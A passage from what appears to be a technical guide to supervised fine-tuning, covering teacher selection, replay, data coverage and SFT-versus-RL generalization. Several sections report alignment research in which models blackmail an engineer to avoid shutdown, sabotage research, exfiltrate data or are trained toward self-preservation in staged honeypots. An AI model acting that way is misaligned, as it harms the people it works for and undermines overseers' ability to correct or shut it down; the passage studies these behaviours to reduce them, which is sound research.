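The quick recovery is the strongest of these results because it shows that most of the ability was still there, though it doesn't show which of the teacher's habits interfered. Drawing up to 64 samples per problem narrowed the gap between the damaged and original models but didn't close it, and RL restored performance only in some cases. Style probably explains most of the loss, but not necessarily all of it.

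### The same advice from different writers

Teachers usually differ in both the advice they give and how they write. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) kept the advice nearly fixed while changing the writer. They had GPT-4.1 draft responses that showed one of two traits, concern for animal welfare or a wish to keep operating. Either GPT-4.1 or the student, Qwen3.5-4B, then rewrote each draft to make the reasons for the trait more explicit. The researchers trained the student on each set of rewrites and tested it on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

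The untrained student scored about 73 to 74 percent. Even training on its own rewrites lowered the score, to 67 percent for animal welfare and 69 percent for self-preservation. Rewrites by GPT-4.1 or the stronger Sonnet-5 lowered it to between 57 and 60 percent. Rewrites by Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model from the student's own family, lowered it no more than the student's did. The gap may be specific to some kinds of question, because MMLU scores showed no clear difference between writers and mathematics scores fell about equally whichever model wrote the rewrites.

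GPT-4.1's rewrites had the advantage of instilling both traits more strongly than the student's own rewrites did. Using Qwen3.6-27B, a writer from the student's family, didn't fully close this gap. The student scored 1.65 out of 5 for concern about animals after training on Qwen3.6-27B's rewrites, compared with 2.03 after training on GPT-4.1's.

The teachers whose rewrites had the lowest loss under the student also preserved the most accuracy. The relationship with perplexity was weak in the chat experiments, but those made a different comparison. When prompts and drafts are the same, differences in loss largely reflect phrasing. Between number lists and chat answers, they also reflect subject matter, since random digits are hard for any model to predict.

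### Mixing in the student's own answers

Replay can keep the teacher's stronger effect with fewer side effects. The developer mixes the teacher's demonstrations with ordinary requests answered by the starting model. De la Fuente and Conmy tried this on Qwen3-32B with 9,963 examples written by Claude Opus, each applying a philosophy of impermanence. The philosophy is meant to reduce self-interested misbehaviour, which they measured as the average rate of murder and data exfiltration in staged scenarios. They added 2,956 general requests with Qwen's own reasoning and answers, which made up about 23 percent of the mixture.

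| Training data | GPQA-Diamond | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 40–46% |
| Claude's examples | 48.0% | 2–3% |
| Claude's examples with Qwen's replay mixed in | 68.7% | 4.0% |
| Claude's examples, then Qwen's replay | 71.2% | 41.0% |
| Claude's examples with Sonnet's replay mixed in | 38.9% | 1.0% |
| Qwen's own answers about impermanence | 60.6% | 12.1% |

Replay from the start recovered nearly all the lost accuracy and kept the new behaviour. In one control, replay came only afterwards, and accuracy returned but the behaviour disappeared, an example of the wash-out that a later section covers. In the other, Sonnet answered the same general requests in place of Qwen, and accuracy didn't recover at all. The recovery therefore depended on the student writing the answers, not just on adding ordinary requests.

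The table's results warrant some caution because the mixed-replay result averages three training runs, while the Sonnet control is a single run and the run with replay afterwards came from a separate earlier experiment. The replay prompts were also general, so the model might reason normally about science but poorly about subjects close to impermanence, a possibility De la Fuente and Conmy did not test.

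Much of the lost accuracy came from responses with no readable final answer. After training with Sonnet's replay, the model gave a readable answer on 52.5 percent of the questions, versus 99 percent after a matching run with Qwen's replay. A larger token limit didn't fix this in the damaged models. They also did worse than the starting model on the questions they finished, so a developer should report both the share of questions the model finishes and its accuracy on those questions.

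A simpler partial remedy was to exclude from the training loss the 5 percent of Claude's tokens to which the starting model gave the lowest probability. This raised accuracy to 63.3 percent and left misbehaviour at 4.3 percent. Combining it with replay gave no further benefit, with accuracy at 65.7 percent and misbehaviour rising to 14 percent. *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities* reports that a smaller learning rate can also limit the decline in general ability, although no method it tested removed the trade-off entirely.

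The student's own answers still need checking before they go into the replay set. In *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models on eight tasks in turn. Before each new task, the latest model answered prompts from earlier tasks, and the researchers kept its highest-scoring answers for replay. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average of 13.9 points without replay. With a replay budget of 1 percent, accuracy fell by 4.3 points when the replay data used the original reference answers and by 2.3 points when it used the model's own.

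With a 10 percent budget, accuracy fell by 0.7 points using the model's best answers, 1.4 using reference answers, and 3.5 using the model's worst answers. Ranking answers by the model's confidence worked about as well on average as scoring them with each task's metric, but it let through fluent wrong answers to arithmetic questions.

### Human solutions and wrong answers

The NuminaMath solutions may have made poor demonstrations partly because human writing is less familiar to the student than model-written text. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) asked whether familiar text with a wrong answer could make better demonstrations than correct human text.

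They trained base models on human solutions to competition problems and on solutions by Gemma-2-27B, sorted by whether the final answer was right. They also had Gemma write deliberately flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed these with its correct ones. The table shows the best test score from each training run of the 2-billion-weight Gemma model.

| Training data | Accuracy on MATH500 | Loss at the start |
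|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | 17% | 0.86 |
| Gemma's, right answer | 23% | 0.57 |
| Gemma's, wrong answer | 19% | 0.58 |
| A quarter deliberately flawed | 18% | 0.55 |
| Half deliberately flawed | 14% | 0.59 |
| All deliberately flawed | 8% | 0.59 |

Training on wrong answers beat training on human solutions by two points, a small lead on a test of 500 problems. The lead was much larger on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the same model scored 29 percent after training on human solutions and 40 percent after training on Gemma's wrong ones. The human solutions may have taught the model very little, since it already scored 17 percent on MATH500 before this training, with four examples in its prompt.

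Solutions with wrong final answers often contain mostly sound reasoning. Chandra and colleagues found only minor problems in six of the ten Gemma solutions with wrong answers that they read, and fundamental flaws in four of ten solutions with right answers. The solutions in the bottom row of the table, whose reasoning is wrong throughout, had a far lower starting loss than the human solutions but gave the worst accuracy. A model learns familiar text more easily, including any mistakes in it.

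Correctness mattered more in Countdown, an arithmetic game where each operation has to be exact. Three models scored 34 to 38 percent after training on correct solutions and 16 to 21 percent after training on wrong ones from the same teacher.

Chandra and colleagues also had Gemma-2-27B reword the human solutions without adding details. This raised the 2-billion-weight model's score from 17 to 20 percent and a 9-billion-weight model's from 30 to 37, its best result with any of the data. The solutions' perplexity barely changed, falling from 4.00 to 3.87, so the rewording may have helped in ways that perplexity doesn't capture, such as a clearer layout. The result suggests that developers can have people supply the substance and leave the wording to a model.

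### Choosing between teachers

A teacher's own test scores are a poor guide to how well it teaches. Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher*, compared nine teachers using only questions that all nine had answered correctly, and found that stronger teachers did not consistently produce stronger students. They then estimated how large a change each correct answer would demand of the student:

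$$S = (1-\lambda)\,d_A^2\,\lVert\mu_A\rVert^2 + \lambda\,d_A d_Q\,\mu_A^{\top}\mu_Q$$

Here $d_A$ and $d_Q$ are the student's average loss per token on the answer and the question, $\mu_A$ and $\mu_Q$ are the averages of its normalised internal representations of each, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. The score is low when the answer is easy to predict and its tokens don't all change the weights in the same direction. For each question, the method samples a training answer from the lowest-scoring group, and it recalculates the scores as the student changes. With answers from 30 teachers, it beat the best rival method by 3 to 3.5 points on average in three Qwen2.5 students, while selecting by perplexity alone did far worse.

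Two quicker tests need no fine-tuning. *The Signal is in the Steps* (2025) scores a teacher by the probability the student assigns to each short step of the teacher's reasoning, given only the text just before it. This ranked the teachers in the same order with about 200 prompts as with 817. Scoring whole responses was less reliable, and for a 32-billion-weight student it picked worse training answers than random selection did. *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) compares only the student's loss on the first tokens, so the teachers don't have to write full reasoning traces. The teacher's own training can also matter. *Ministral 3* (2026), a report on models from the company Mistral, found that a teacher tuned on human preferences gave better SFT results than a version of that teacher trained with SFT alone.

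All these methods favour answers that suit the student, but a student may also have more to learn from unfamiliar ones. In *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) collected answers to mathematics problems from two teachers. For each problem, they trained students on either the answer to which the student assigned the highest probability or the one to which it assigned the lowest. After one epoch, training on the most probable answers gave better results in nearly every comparison. After five epochs, it still gave better results for students with 1.5 and 3 billion weights, but training on the least probable answers gave better results on six of ten tests for a 7-billion-weight student and on nine of ten for an 8-billion-weight one.

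Some of these wins are by a single question on a 30-question test, and each score is the best of 20 checkpoints. The improbable answers may also have been longer, since the probability of a whole answer falls with its length. The evidence for a reversal is only suggestive, but it is enough to make a one-epoch trial a poor way to choose a teacher for a longer run.

### Having the teacher and student write together

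In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to combine a teacher's solutions with the student's way of writing. In their method, TESSY, the student writes connecting phrases such as "Okay, let's see", and the teacher writes the parts that solve the problem. The two models take turns, each writing up to 20 tokens at a time. A small classifier finds where the text stops being the kind that model should write. The software discards everything after that point, and the other model continues from there. The student writes the whole final answer.

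The experiment used 80,000 programming problems, including repeats, with GPT-OSS-120B as the teacher and Qwen3-8B as the student. The table shows percentage scores on two programming tests after up to nine epochs.

| Who wrote the training data | LiveCodeBench v5 | OJBench |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 55.1 | 18.8 |
| Teacher alone | 41.3 | 8.7 |
| Student, with the teacher choosing the best of five answers | 54.6 | 18.3 |
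| Student, after seeing the teacher's answer | 51.5 | 14.2 |
| Teacher and student in turns (TESSY) | 62.9 | 25.4 |

The teacher wrote up to 78 percent of the tokens in the joint data, so a fairly small share of student text made a large difference. Training on data the student wrote alone did little good or some harm. A student that has already seen the answer may justify it without showing how to find it, and training on that text would then weaken the student's ability to search for answers. That would explain the fourth row, though the experiment doesn't test it.

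The gain from joint writing may come partly from more complete solutions, not just from style. With a limit of 40,000 tokens, the jointly written solutions scored 11 points higher on OJBench than the teacher's own, and the teacher caught up only when it could write up to 64,000 tokens. A swap between two students gives more direct evidence that the fit between data and student matters. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B each scored 2 to 3 points lower on OJBench when trained on data written with the other.

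When the teacher was a larger Qwen model, joint writing was only 1.1 points better than using the teacher alone. The added complexity of joint writing is therefore most worthwhile when a teacher from another model family has a skill the student lacks.

### A rule for choosing the writer

For a change in manner or policy, the student model should write its own demonstrations if a good prompt gets it to do so reliably enough. The developer samples several replies per request, keeps those that pass the evaluation's scoring rule, and removes the special prompt before training. This method almost certainly suits the refund assistant, because most chat models can ask for an order number when told to.

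If too few replies pass, or the behaviour stays weak after training, the developer should move to a stronger teacher. The developer should try a model from the student's own family first, and can use the quick tests above to help rank the others. The training mixture should then include replay from the first step, with about a quarter of the examples as a starting point, and the evaluation should include hard problems that need long reasoning. Staff are most useful for deciding what a good reply contains and correcting the cases that every model gets wrong. A model can reword their corrections, as long as someone checks that the meaning hasn't changed.

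The main exception is base models, which may not yet have a settled way of reasoning. Ren and colleagues got their large gains by training base models on another model's traces, and the results were similar when DeepSeek-R1 wrote the traces instead of Qwen3-32B. But starting from a base model isn't necessarily better. When Huang and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen3-8B on the same programming data, it improved but still scored 11 points lower than the ready-made reasoning model on OJBench.

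Larger students that will train for several epochs are another exception. They may gain more from unfamiliar solutions, so the developer should compare both kinds of data over the full length of training. In tasks like Countdown, where one wrong step ruins the result, correctness should come before fit. If the output is only a label or a short list of numbers, the student has no reasoning to imitate, so the developer can choose the most accurate writer available.

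## Covering the situations the model will meet

A set of demonstrations can leave out an important situation even if every demonstration is correct and comes from a suitable writer. If every customer in the refund assistant's training data has an order number, nothing in the data shows what to do for a customer who has lost theirs. The assistant might keep asking for the number, search by email address, or issue the refund without checking. What it does will depend on what the starting model would have done and on which demonstrations the network treats as similar.

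Training data can have three kinds of gaps. It may lack a kind of prompt, such as requests in Spanish. It may lack a way of solving the problem. For example, if every demonstration finds the order by its number, the model doesn't learn to find it by date and address. It may also lack situations that the model gets into by making mistakes, such as having already opened the wrong order. Developers easily overlook these situations because people who write good demonstrations don't make the same mistakes as the model.

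### How small errors add up

Because of teacher forcing, the model gets no practice in continuing from its own mistakes, so in use one odd token can lead to text unlike anything it trained on. Suppose each token has a probability $\epsilon$ of taking the model off familiar ground in this way. The chance that this happens at least once in $T$ tokens is

$$1 - (1-\epsilon)^T$$

If each token has a 0.1 percent chance of taking the model into a situation unlike its training data, the chance of this happening at least once in 1,000 tokens is about 63 percent. At 0.01 percent per token, it is about 10 percent. Researchers in imitation learning, which trains robots and other agents to copy an expert, call this the problem of compounding errors. If the model never returns to familiar situations, the number of tokens it writes in unfamiliar ones grows faster than the length of the response. At 0.01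 percent per token, a 1,000-token response has on average 48 such tokens, and a 2,000-token response has 187.

The formula assumes that every token has the same independent chance of error, but real errors cluster on certain prompts. An error rate of 0.1 percent means an average of one error per 1,000-token response. If all the errors occur on a tenth of the prompts, only 10 percent of responses are affected, rather than the 63 percent the formula predicts, and the developer can fix most of the problem by finding those prompts.

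The calculation also assumes that the model never recovers, which matters even more. If a model that has strayed has a 5 percent chance of recovering at each token, it takes 20 tokens on average to recover. With a 0.1 percent risk of straying at each token, the chance that it is in unfamiliar text at the end of a long response then falls from 63 percent to about 2 percent. The model may also handle unfamiliar text well.

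Demonstrations that include recoveries from mistakes can teach a model to recover from its own. Ren and colleagues compared Qwen3-14B's answers to the same geometry problem after 40 and 640 steps of training on long reasoning traces. At 40 steps, the model derived an equation it couldn't solve, repeatedly wrote that it was stuck, and ran out of tokens. At 640 steps, it made an arithmetic error, solved the problem a second way, found that the results differed, and corrected the faulty step.

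A model can write "wait" or "let me recheck" without recovering from a mistake. At step 40 of training, the model used such phrases 26 times per 1,000 tokens in its wrong answers to graduate-level science questions and 15 times in its right ones. By the end of training, the rates were 10 and 9. On one problem, Qwen3-1.7B, trained on the same traces, wrote dozens of times that it should check the same three numbers, until it reached the token limit.

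Some mistakes can't be undone. In the puzzle Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so a single push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. If each move had a 1 percent chance of being such a mistake, 26 percent of 30-move games would be lost. Paying a refund to the wrong person can be similarly hard to reverse. In such tasks, the demonstrations have to prevent the first error. When a mistake can be undone, the developer can let the model attempt the task, stop it at an error, and have a better writer continue from that point, masking the faulty text from the loss.

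### The claim that SFT memorizes

RL trains a model on responses it has sampled, so the model automatically gets practice with its own mistakes. This is one reason to expect RL to prepare a model better for new situations. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) provide the best-known evidence in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, using two tasks whose rules they could change after training.

In the card game GeneralPoints, the model must combine the numbers on four cards into an equation that equals 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt included these new values. In V-IRL, a navigation task set in real streets, the model follows directions to a destination. Training used compass directions such as "northeast", and the test used relative ones such as "slightly left". Both tasks had a text version and a version with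 images.

Chu and colleagues first trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B with some SFT, then continued with either more SFT or RL, using equal amounts of computation. The table shows the percentage of card games solved and the percentage of correct navigation steps under the changed rules.

| Task | Shared starting point | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
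| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

The results were similar when the test changed the images instead of the rules. After training on black suits, the model's score on red suits rose from 23.6 to 41.2 percent with RL and fell to 13.7 percent with SFT. After training on routes in New York, its score in other cities rose from 16.7 to 77.8 percent with RL and fell to 11.1 percent with SFT.

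These differences are large, but the paper's title overstates what they show. RL's gains on the new card rules were only 3 to 4 points, and they depended on letting the model revise its answer after feedback from an automatic checker. On the text version, the gain was 0.5 points with one round of checking and 6 points with ten. RL also needed SFT first. It failed in every run when applied directly to the untuned Llama model, because the model's rambling answers gave the checker nothing to score. RL also couldn't restore performance under the new rules when it started from a checkpoint with too much SFT.

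The 1.3 percent score in navigation is also much lower than a model would get by choosing at random from a handful of relative directions, so the SFT model was probably still answering with compass points. It may have chosen the right direction without following the instruction to express it in relative terms.

*RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) also calls the slogan over-simplified. In two models, out-of-distribution performance peaked early in SFT and then declined, and later RL mainly restored what had been lost. (A later section covers how to measure such forgetting.)

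### One prompt template and no reasoning

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) tested the suspicion about ignored instructions directly in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*. (This is not the Lin who introduced URIAL.) They repeated the card experiment and added Sokoban, using Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained the models on Sokoban with the moves named "up", "down", "left" and "right". When they then told the models to use other names, such as the numbers 1 to 4, the success rate fell to zero.

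In a fake version of the game, the prompt asked for numbers but the software accepted only the original words. Qwen solved 93 percent of these puzzles and Llama 90 percent, nearly as many as in the ordinary game. The models could still play, but their answers no longer depended on the part of the prompt that never changed in training. Ignoring that part didn't raise the loss, because the same four words were always right.

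To remedy this, Lin and colleagues varied that part. For each training example, they drew four random words as names for the moves and stated in the prompt what each word meant. In the card game, they varied the values of the face cards. They also tried adding reasoning traces to the demonstrations. The table gives Qwen's success rates in percent.

| Training | Sokoban as trained | Symbols as move names | Larger grid, two boxes | Cards as trained | Face cards worth 7 | Face cards worth 11, 12, 13 |
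|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 98 | 0 | 19 | 61 | 25 | 6 |
| Answers, varied prompts | 91 | 84 | 9 | 78 | 70 | 7 |
| Reasoning traces | 100 | 22 | 28 | 95 | 90 | 86 |
| Traces, varied prompts | 100 | 100 | 40 | 96 | 93 | 89 |
| RL after brief SFT | 90 | 55 | 10 | 93 | 87 | 80 |

Varied prompts fixed the problem with renamed moves but didn't help with harder puzzles. They raised the score only from 6 to 7 percent in the last column, which repeats Chu and colleagues' original card test, while reasoning traces raised it to 86 percent. That test involves numbers above 10 as well as a new instruction, so a model that had learned to produce an equation directly may not have been able to do the arithmetic. Qwen also solved only 1 percent of the fake card games, so it wasn't just applying the old card values. The fixed template explains most of the failure in Sokoban, but missing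 reasoning explains more of the card-test failure that started the dispute than the template does.

SFT with both changes beat RL in every column of the table, though the comparison somewhat favours SFT. Lin and colleagues took the reasoning traces from correct answers by a Qwen3-8B model they had already trained with RL on the same games. For each method, they reported the checkpoint with the best average score on the tests themselves. Llama's RL run was weak, reaching only 43 percent on ordinary Sokoban, but it still beat SFT by 37 percent to 23 when Llama had to combine five cards. The experiment shows that SFT can generalize in this way, but here it relied on data from a model trained with RL.

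The refund assistant could easily develop the same fault. If the prompt in every demonstration gives a 45-day limit, the assistant can learn to answer "45" regardless of the policy text. When the shop changes the limit to 30 days, the assistant will still answer 45. Demonstrations with limits of 14, 30 and 60 days, each with the matching answer, teach it to take the limit from the policy text.

### Rare ways of solving a problem

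Earlier comparisons also gave SFT less data than RL. In a typical run, RL samples eight solutions to each problem, whereas an SFT set contains one. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the gap this explains. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with GRPO and with SFT, then tested it on mathematics and on twelve other reasoning tasks. RL raised the average score on the other tasks from 33.8 to 43.8.

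With one correct solution per problem, or about 15,000 examples, SFT matched RL in mathematics but fell behind on the other tasks. Restricting the set to the roughly 10,000 problems that the RL run had solved at least once helped somewhat. Hou and colleagues then nearly closed the gap by training on as many correct solutions to each problem as RL had found, about 39,000 in all. When they added 98,000 solutions with wrong answers, to match everything RL had sampled, SFT matched or slightly beat RL. Wrong solutions often contain sound steps, as Chandra and colleagues' results also suggested. A separate control for the amount of computation also supported the conclusion that data size mattered.

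To find out what the extra solutions contributed, Hou and colleagues had Qwen3-32B label the methods in each one. After they merged similar labels, 138 methods remained, and a few accounted for most uses. They counted a method as covered if it appeared at least 100 times in a data set, and called the least frequent fifth of methods the tail. Sets with two, four or eight solutions per problem covered more of the tail than sets with one. Models trained on the larger sets also used tail methods more often on general academic questions, and solved more questions with them.

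Part of this increase follows from how the threshold is defined. A method that appears 13 times among single solutions will appear about 104 times when there are eight solutions per problem, even if its share of the data hasn't changed. The link to better scores is only a correlation, since everything else in the data grew too. Showing that rare methods cause the improvement would require comparing two training sets of equal size, one with the rare methods and one without.

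Hou and colleagues' simplified mathematical model gives a reason to expect this effect. They analysed a network with one attention layer and $K$ correct ways to answer each question. If a new test requires a method that makes up at least $1/\log K$ of the SFT data (about 22 percent when there are 100 methods), the trained network almost always answers correctly. If the method's share is below $1/K$ (1 percent), the network is right at most half the time. RL does well on all the methods, because its reward is the total probability of correct answers and the update spreads probability evenly among them. Collecting more solutions from the same mixture doesn't raise a method's expected share of the data, so the theory supports deliberately adding rare methods more directly than it supports collecting a larger random sample.

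Some of RL's apparent advantage in reasoning on these tests may really be an advantage in formatting. On MMLU-Pro, whose questions have up to ten options, the base model scored 9.2 percent and the RL model 45.7. SFT on single solutions from the stronger Qwen3-14B gave 1.1 percent. Guessing would do better, so the scoring software probably couldn't read most of the answers.

The source of the solutions also mattered. The best large set took 90 percent of its solutions from the model that Hou and colleagues had trained with RL and 10 percent from Qwen3-14B. In a repeat with Qwen3-8B-Base, an even mixture of the two matched RL on the general tasks (42.6 versus 42.5), while Qwen3-14B's solutions alone scored 39.7. The recipe still requires an RL run first, so it is useful when an RL-trained relative of the student already exists or when several students can share the data.

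*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), which studies models that take images as well as text, also attributes the difference to the data and proposes filtering as a remedy. RL methods such as GRPO already filter in effect, because they learn little from problems that the model always solves or always fails.

### SFT and GRPO on the same questions

When the SFT data come from a stronger teacher, the ranking can reverse. Ren and colleagues trained the Qwen3-14B base model with either SFT or GRPO, using the same pool of mathematics questions, batch size, maximum response length and number of updates. They ran GRPO with two versions of its reward for correct formatting, and the table shows the one that did better on reasoning.

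| Test | Base model | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 77.8 | 95.1 | 86.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 14.7 | 66.0 | 19.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.5 | 55.1 | 44.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 44.1 | 63.3 | 51.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 61.8 | 74.4 | 70.9 |

SFT did best on all five tests, including the three outside mathematics. Results on tests of other abilities were mixed. For example, GRPO gave more helpful answers to questions about common misconceptions, and one of its two versions followed explicit instructions slightly better than SFT did.

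The two methods used the same questions, but SFT copied verified reasoning by Qwen3-32B, whereas GRPO had to find good solutions among the base model's own attempts. Ren and colleagues also didn't match the total computation, and they warn that GRPO is sensitive to the design of its reward and can lose variety in its samples too early. A better-tuned or longer GRPO run might have done much better. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about which method is better in general, but it does refute the claim that SFT on one subject can't improve others.

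In these experiments, most of the problem came from narrow data. SFT failed badly when the prompts followed one template and the responses contained only answers, but it did as well as RL when the data had varied prompts, reasoning and several solutions to each problem. RL's remaining advantage is that it produces suitable data as it runs, including responses that start from the model's own mistakes. A developer using SFT has to supply that variety some other way.

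### Chat data for a model that acts

Gaps in coverage also affect production models. In 2025, Anthropic tested its own and other companies' models in fictional dilemmas where the model acted through tools, for example by sending email. Claude 4 models sometimes behaved very badly, including blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues considered three possible causes. The safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, training for other abilities might have had a harmful side effect, or the safety training might have left a gap.

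Kutasov and colleagues now think the gap was largely responsible. Almost all of the data meant to make the model helpful, honest and harmless was ordinary chat without tool use, which had been enough when people mostly used the models for conversation. Most of this data was used for RL from human feedback rather than SFT, but the coverage problem is the same. They suggest that in a situation unlike any in the data, the model fell back on expectations from pretraining and treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story, in which an AI often turns on its makers.

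To test this, they changed the AI's name in a scenario where Claude Sonnet 4 had a chance to sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved significantly more often under randomly chosen names than under the name Claude. Its safety training apparently depended in part on the model playing the character of Claude. But it still misbehaved quite often as Claude, so the name explains only part of the problem. The test also can't show that science fiction caused the behaviour, because any unfamiliar name moves the prompt further from the training data.

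Other evidence counts against the first two causes. Misbehaviour declined during later RL training, even in a run without any of the new remedies, which would be surprising if that training were encouraging it. Better safety data also reduced misbehaviour, as the next section describes.

### When the categories are covered but the cases are not

Including some examples from each category of use may not be enough. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, built a data set for detecting hallucinations, with about 43,000 pairs of sound and faulty examples in Chinese and English. The pairs cover factual text and records of agents using tools. Language models made the faulty examples by inserting errors into sound ones. The researchers then used LoRA to train Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B as detectors on 5,000 pairs.

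Both detectors improved on held-out test cases from the same data set. On benchmarks from other sources, they did much better on Chinese text but worse on English text and agent tasks. The source data contained all three categories, and English text was the largest.

Qiu and colleagues think the benchmarks differed from their data in the types of error and the complexity of the surrounding text. If so, the detectors had learned to spot the kinds of error inserted into that data, which only partly overlap with the errors in other data. Flawed labels may also have contributed to the drop on agent tasks. When people checked samples, 84 percent of the inserted errors in Chinese agent records and 92 percent in English ones were valid, compared with about 98 percent in text. Flawed labels can't explain the drop on English text, where the labels were good. A test set from the same source as the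 training data would not have revealed either failure.

### Listing and sampling situations

The developer should list situations before collecting any demonstrations, because the requests that are easiest to collect tend to resemble each other. Past requests are the best place to start, but they show only how people used the old system. The written policy can fill some of the gaps. For one training set, Kutasov and colleagues split Claude's constitution into small sections and generated scenarios for each. Staff can add unusual cases they remember, and the developer should include planned uses that have no past requests, such as giving the assistant access to payments.

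It then helps to break the situations down into features that vary separately. For the refund assistant, the list might look like this:

| Feature | Values |
|---|---|
| Order number | given, missing, wrong, several orders |
| Customer's manner | neutral, upset, threatening to sue, joking |
| Language | English, Spanish, a mixture, machine-translated |
| Channel | chat, email, web form, another company's AI agent |
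| Tools | none, order search, payments, a search that returns an error |

These five features have 1,024 combinations, too many to cover one by one. But 16 well-chosen combinations include every pair of values, such as a missing order number together with a failed search. Software for planning experiments can find them. The developer can then add any combinations of three or more values known to be risky.

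A random sample of past requests may contain too few rare cases. If a situation occurs once in 500 requests, a sample of 1,000 will contain two cases on average and has a 14 percent chance of containing none. It is better to set a minimum of perhaps 20 examples for each value and each risky combination, then fill the rest of the set in proportion to real use. Extra examples of a rare situation do little harm when the prompt makes the situation clear, because training matches the model's probabilities to the frequencies in the data within each context. When the prompt is ambiguous, the extra examples can make the model treat it as the rare case too often. If threats to sue are over-represented, for instance, the assistant may respond to a mild complaint as if it were a threat.

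Training examples need to vary the details that the model should read from the prompt, such as tool names, the return period, and the wording and order of the instructions. The correct response should change to match. For tasks with several valid approaches, the developer can sample about eight solutions per problem, have a model label the method each one uses, and keep extra examples of the rare methods that work.

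The developer can't put the model's own mistakes on the list in advance. To find them, the developer trains a first version on part of the data, runs it through every situation on the list, and notes where it goes wrong. The text up to and including each mistake then becomes the start of a new demonstration that shows how to recover.

Before this training, the developer should set aside whole values for testing, as well as random examples. For example, if the training data contain no email requests, the score on email shows how well the behaviour carries over to a channel the model hasn't seen. The test should also include requests that someone else wrote or collected, since the developer's own examples may share unnoticed quirks. After the test, the developer can add demonstrations for the reserved values and train the final version, keeping back some fresh examples of each value to check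 it.

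## Making the behaviour carry over to new situations

The refund assistant will eventually get a request that isn't on the developer's list of situations, however long the list is. Its response will depend on the rule it has learned, and correct demonstrations usually fit more than one rule. Suppose that in every demonstration the customer bought clothes and the assistant asks for an order number. The intended rule may be "ask when a customer wants a refund", but the demonstrations also fit a narrower rule, "ask when a customer wants to return clothing", and a broader one, "begin every reply by asking". A model following any of these rules would predict the demonstrated replies equally well, so a low training loss doesn't show which one it learned.

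### Stating the policy in the response

One remedy is to put the rule into the training text. De la Fuente and Conmy tried this with a format rule, putting the final answer in a box. They used LoRA to train Qwen3-4B on 150 elementary arithmetic and algebra problems, each with a worked solution by GPT-4.1 that ended in a boxed answer. They then gave the model requests unrelated to mathematics, such as requests for gift ideas, facts and technical help. Boxes aren't normally wanted in these replies, but the rule stands in for behaviour that a developer wants everywhere, such as a customer-service assistant always naming its company.

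In some runs, every training response opened with the same added sentence. The table shows how often the trained models boxed their answers to questions outside mathematics.

| Sentence added to each training response | Non-mathematics answers boxed |
|---|---|
| None | 10.3% |
| A statement that the writer always boxes the final answer | 94.5% |
| The same statement, with the boxed answers left out of the loss | 97.4% |
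| "This is one question from a larger set of problems." | 62.5% |
| "I always put my full effort into every question" | 44.5% |
| Other unrelated sentences | 21.5–24.7% |

From the examples alone, the model learned to box answers to mathematics questions and little else. Adding the stated policy led it to box nearly all its answers, even when the loss excluded the boxes themselves. The model apparently learned to write the policy, which then made a box the likely way to finish. In a separate run with a newer model and five times as many examples, the model still boxed 95.6 percent of answers even though paraphrases of the policy appeared anywhere from the first to the fifth sentence.

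De la Fuente and Conmy can't explain why an unrelated sentence had so large an effect. They suggest that the wording about a set of problems may lead the model to treat any request as a problem with a formatted answer. That wouldn't explain the last row, where sentences with no such hint still doubled the rate. Perhaps any fixed opening makes a new response resemble the training responses, and the model then continues with the rest of the trained pattern. Whatever the cause, only the difference between 62.5 and 94.5 percent is clearly due to the policy's content.

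### Reasons in Claude's safety training

The box experiment imitates work at Anthropic on a small scale. Claude 4 models had behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, partly because their safety data contained almost no tool use. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 further on several data sets, then measured how often it committed blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime in honeypots, which are scenarios that offer the model a harmful way to reach its goal.

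The researchers first had Claude respond to tens of thousands of similar honeypots, used a model to discard the responses in which it misbehaved, and trained on about 10,000 of the rest. Although every demonstration showed good behaviour, the rate of misconduct fell only from 22 to 15 percent. Filtering with the preference model that scored Claude's answers in RL worked even less well.

They then added a system prompt while sampling Claude's responses, and removed it before training. The prompt told Claude to acknowledge uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. The actions in the transcripts stayed the same, but the explanations changed. In one response written without the added prompt, Claude refuses to sabotage a rival system after mostly analysing its assigned goals, whereas in one written with it, Claude considers its ethical obligations, plans to document the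 problem openly and looks for proper channels to raise it.

| Training data | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 22% |
| Honeypots, filtered for correct conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots, with reasoning about values | 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
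| Advice, without rewriting the prompts | – | 2% |
| Advice, without rewriting the responses | – | 19% |

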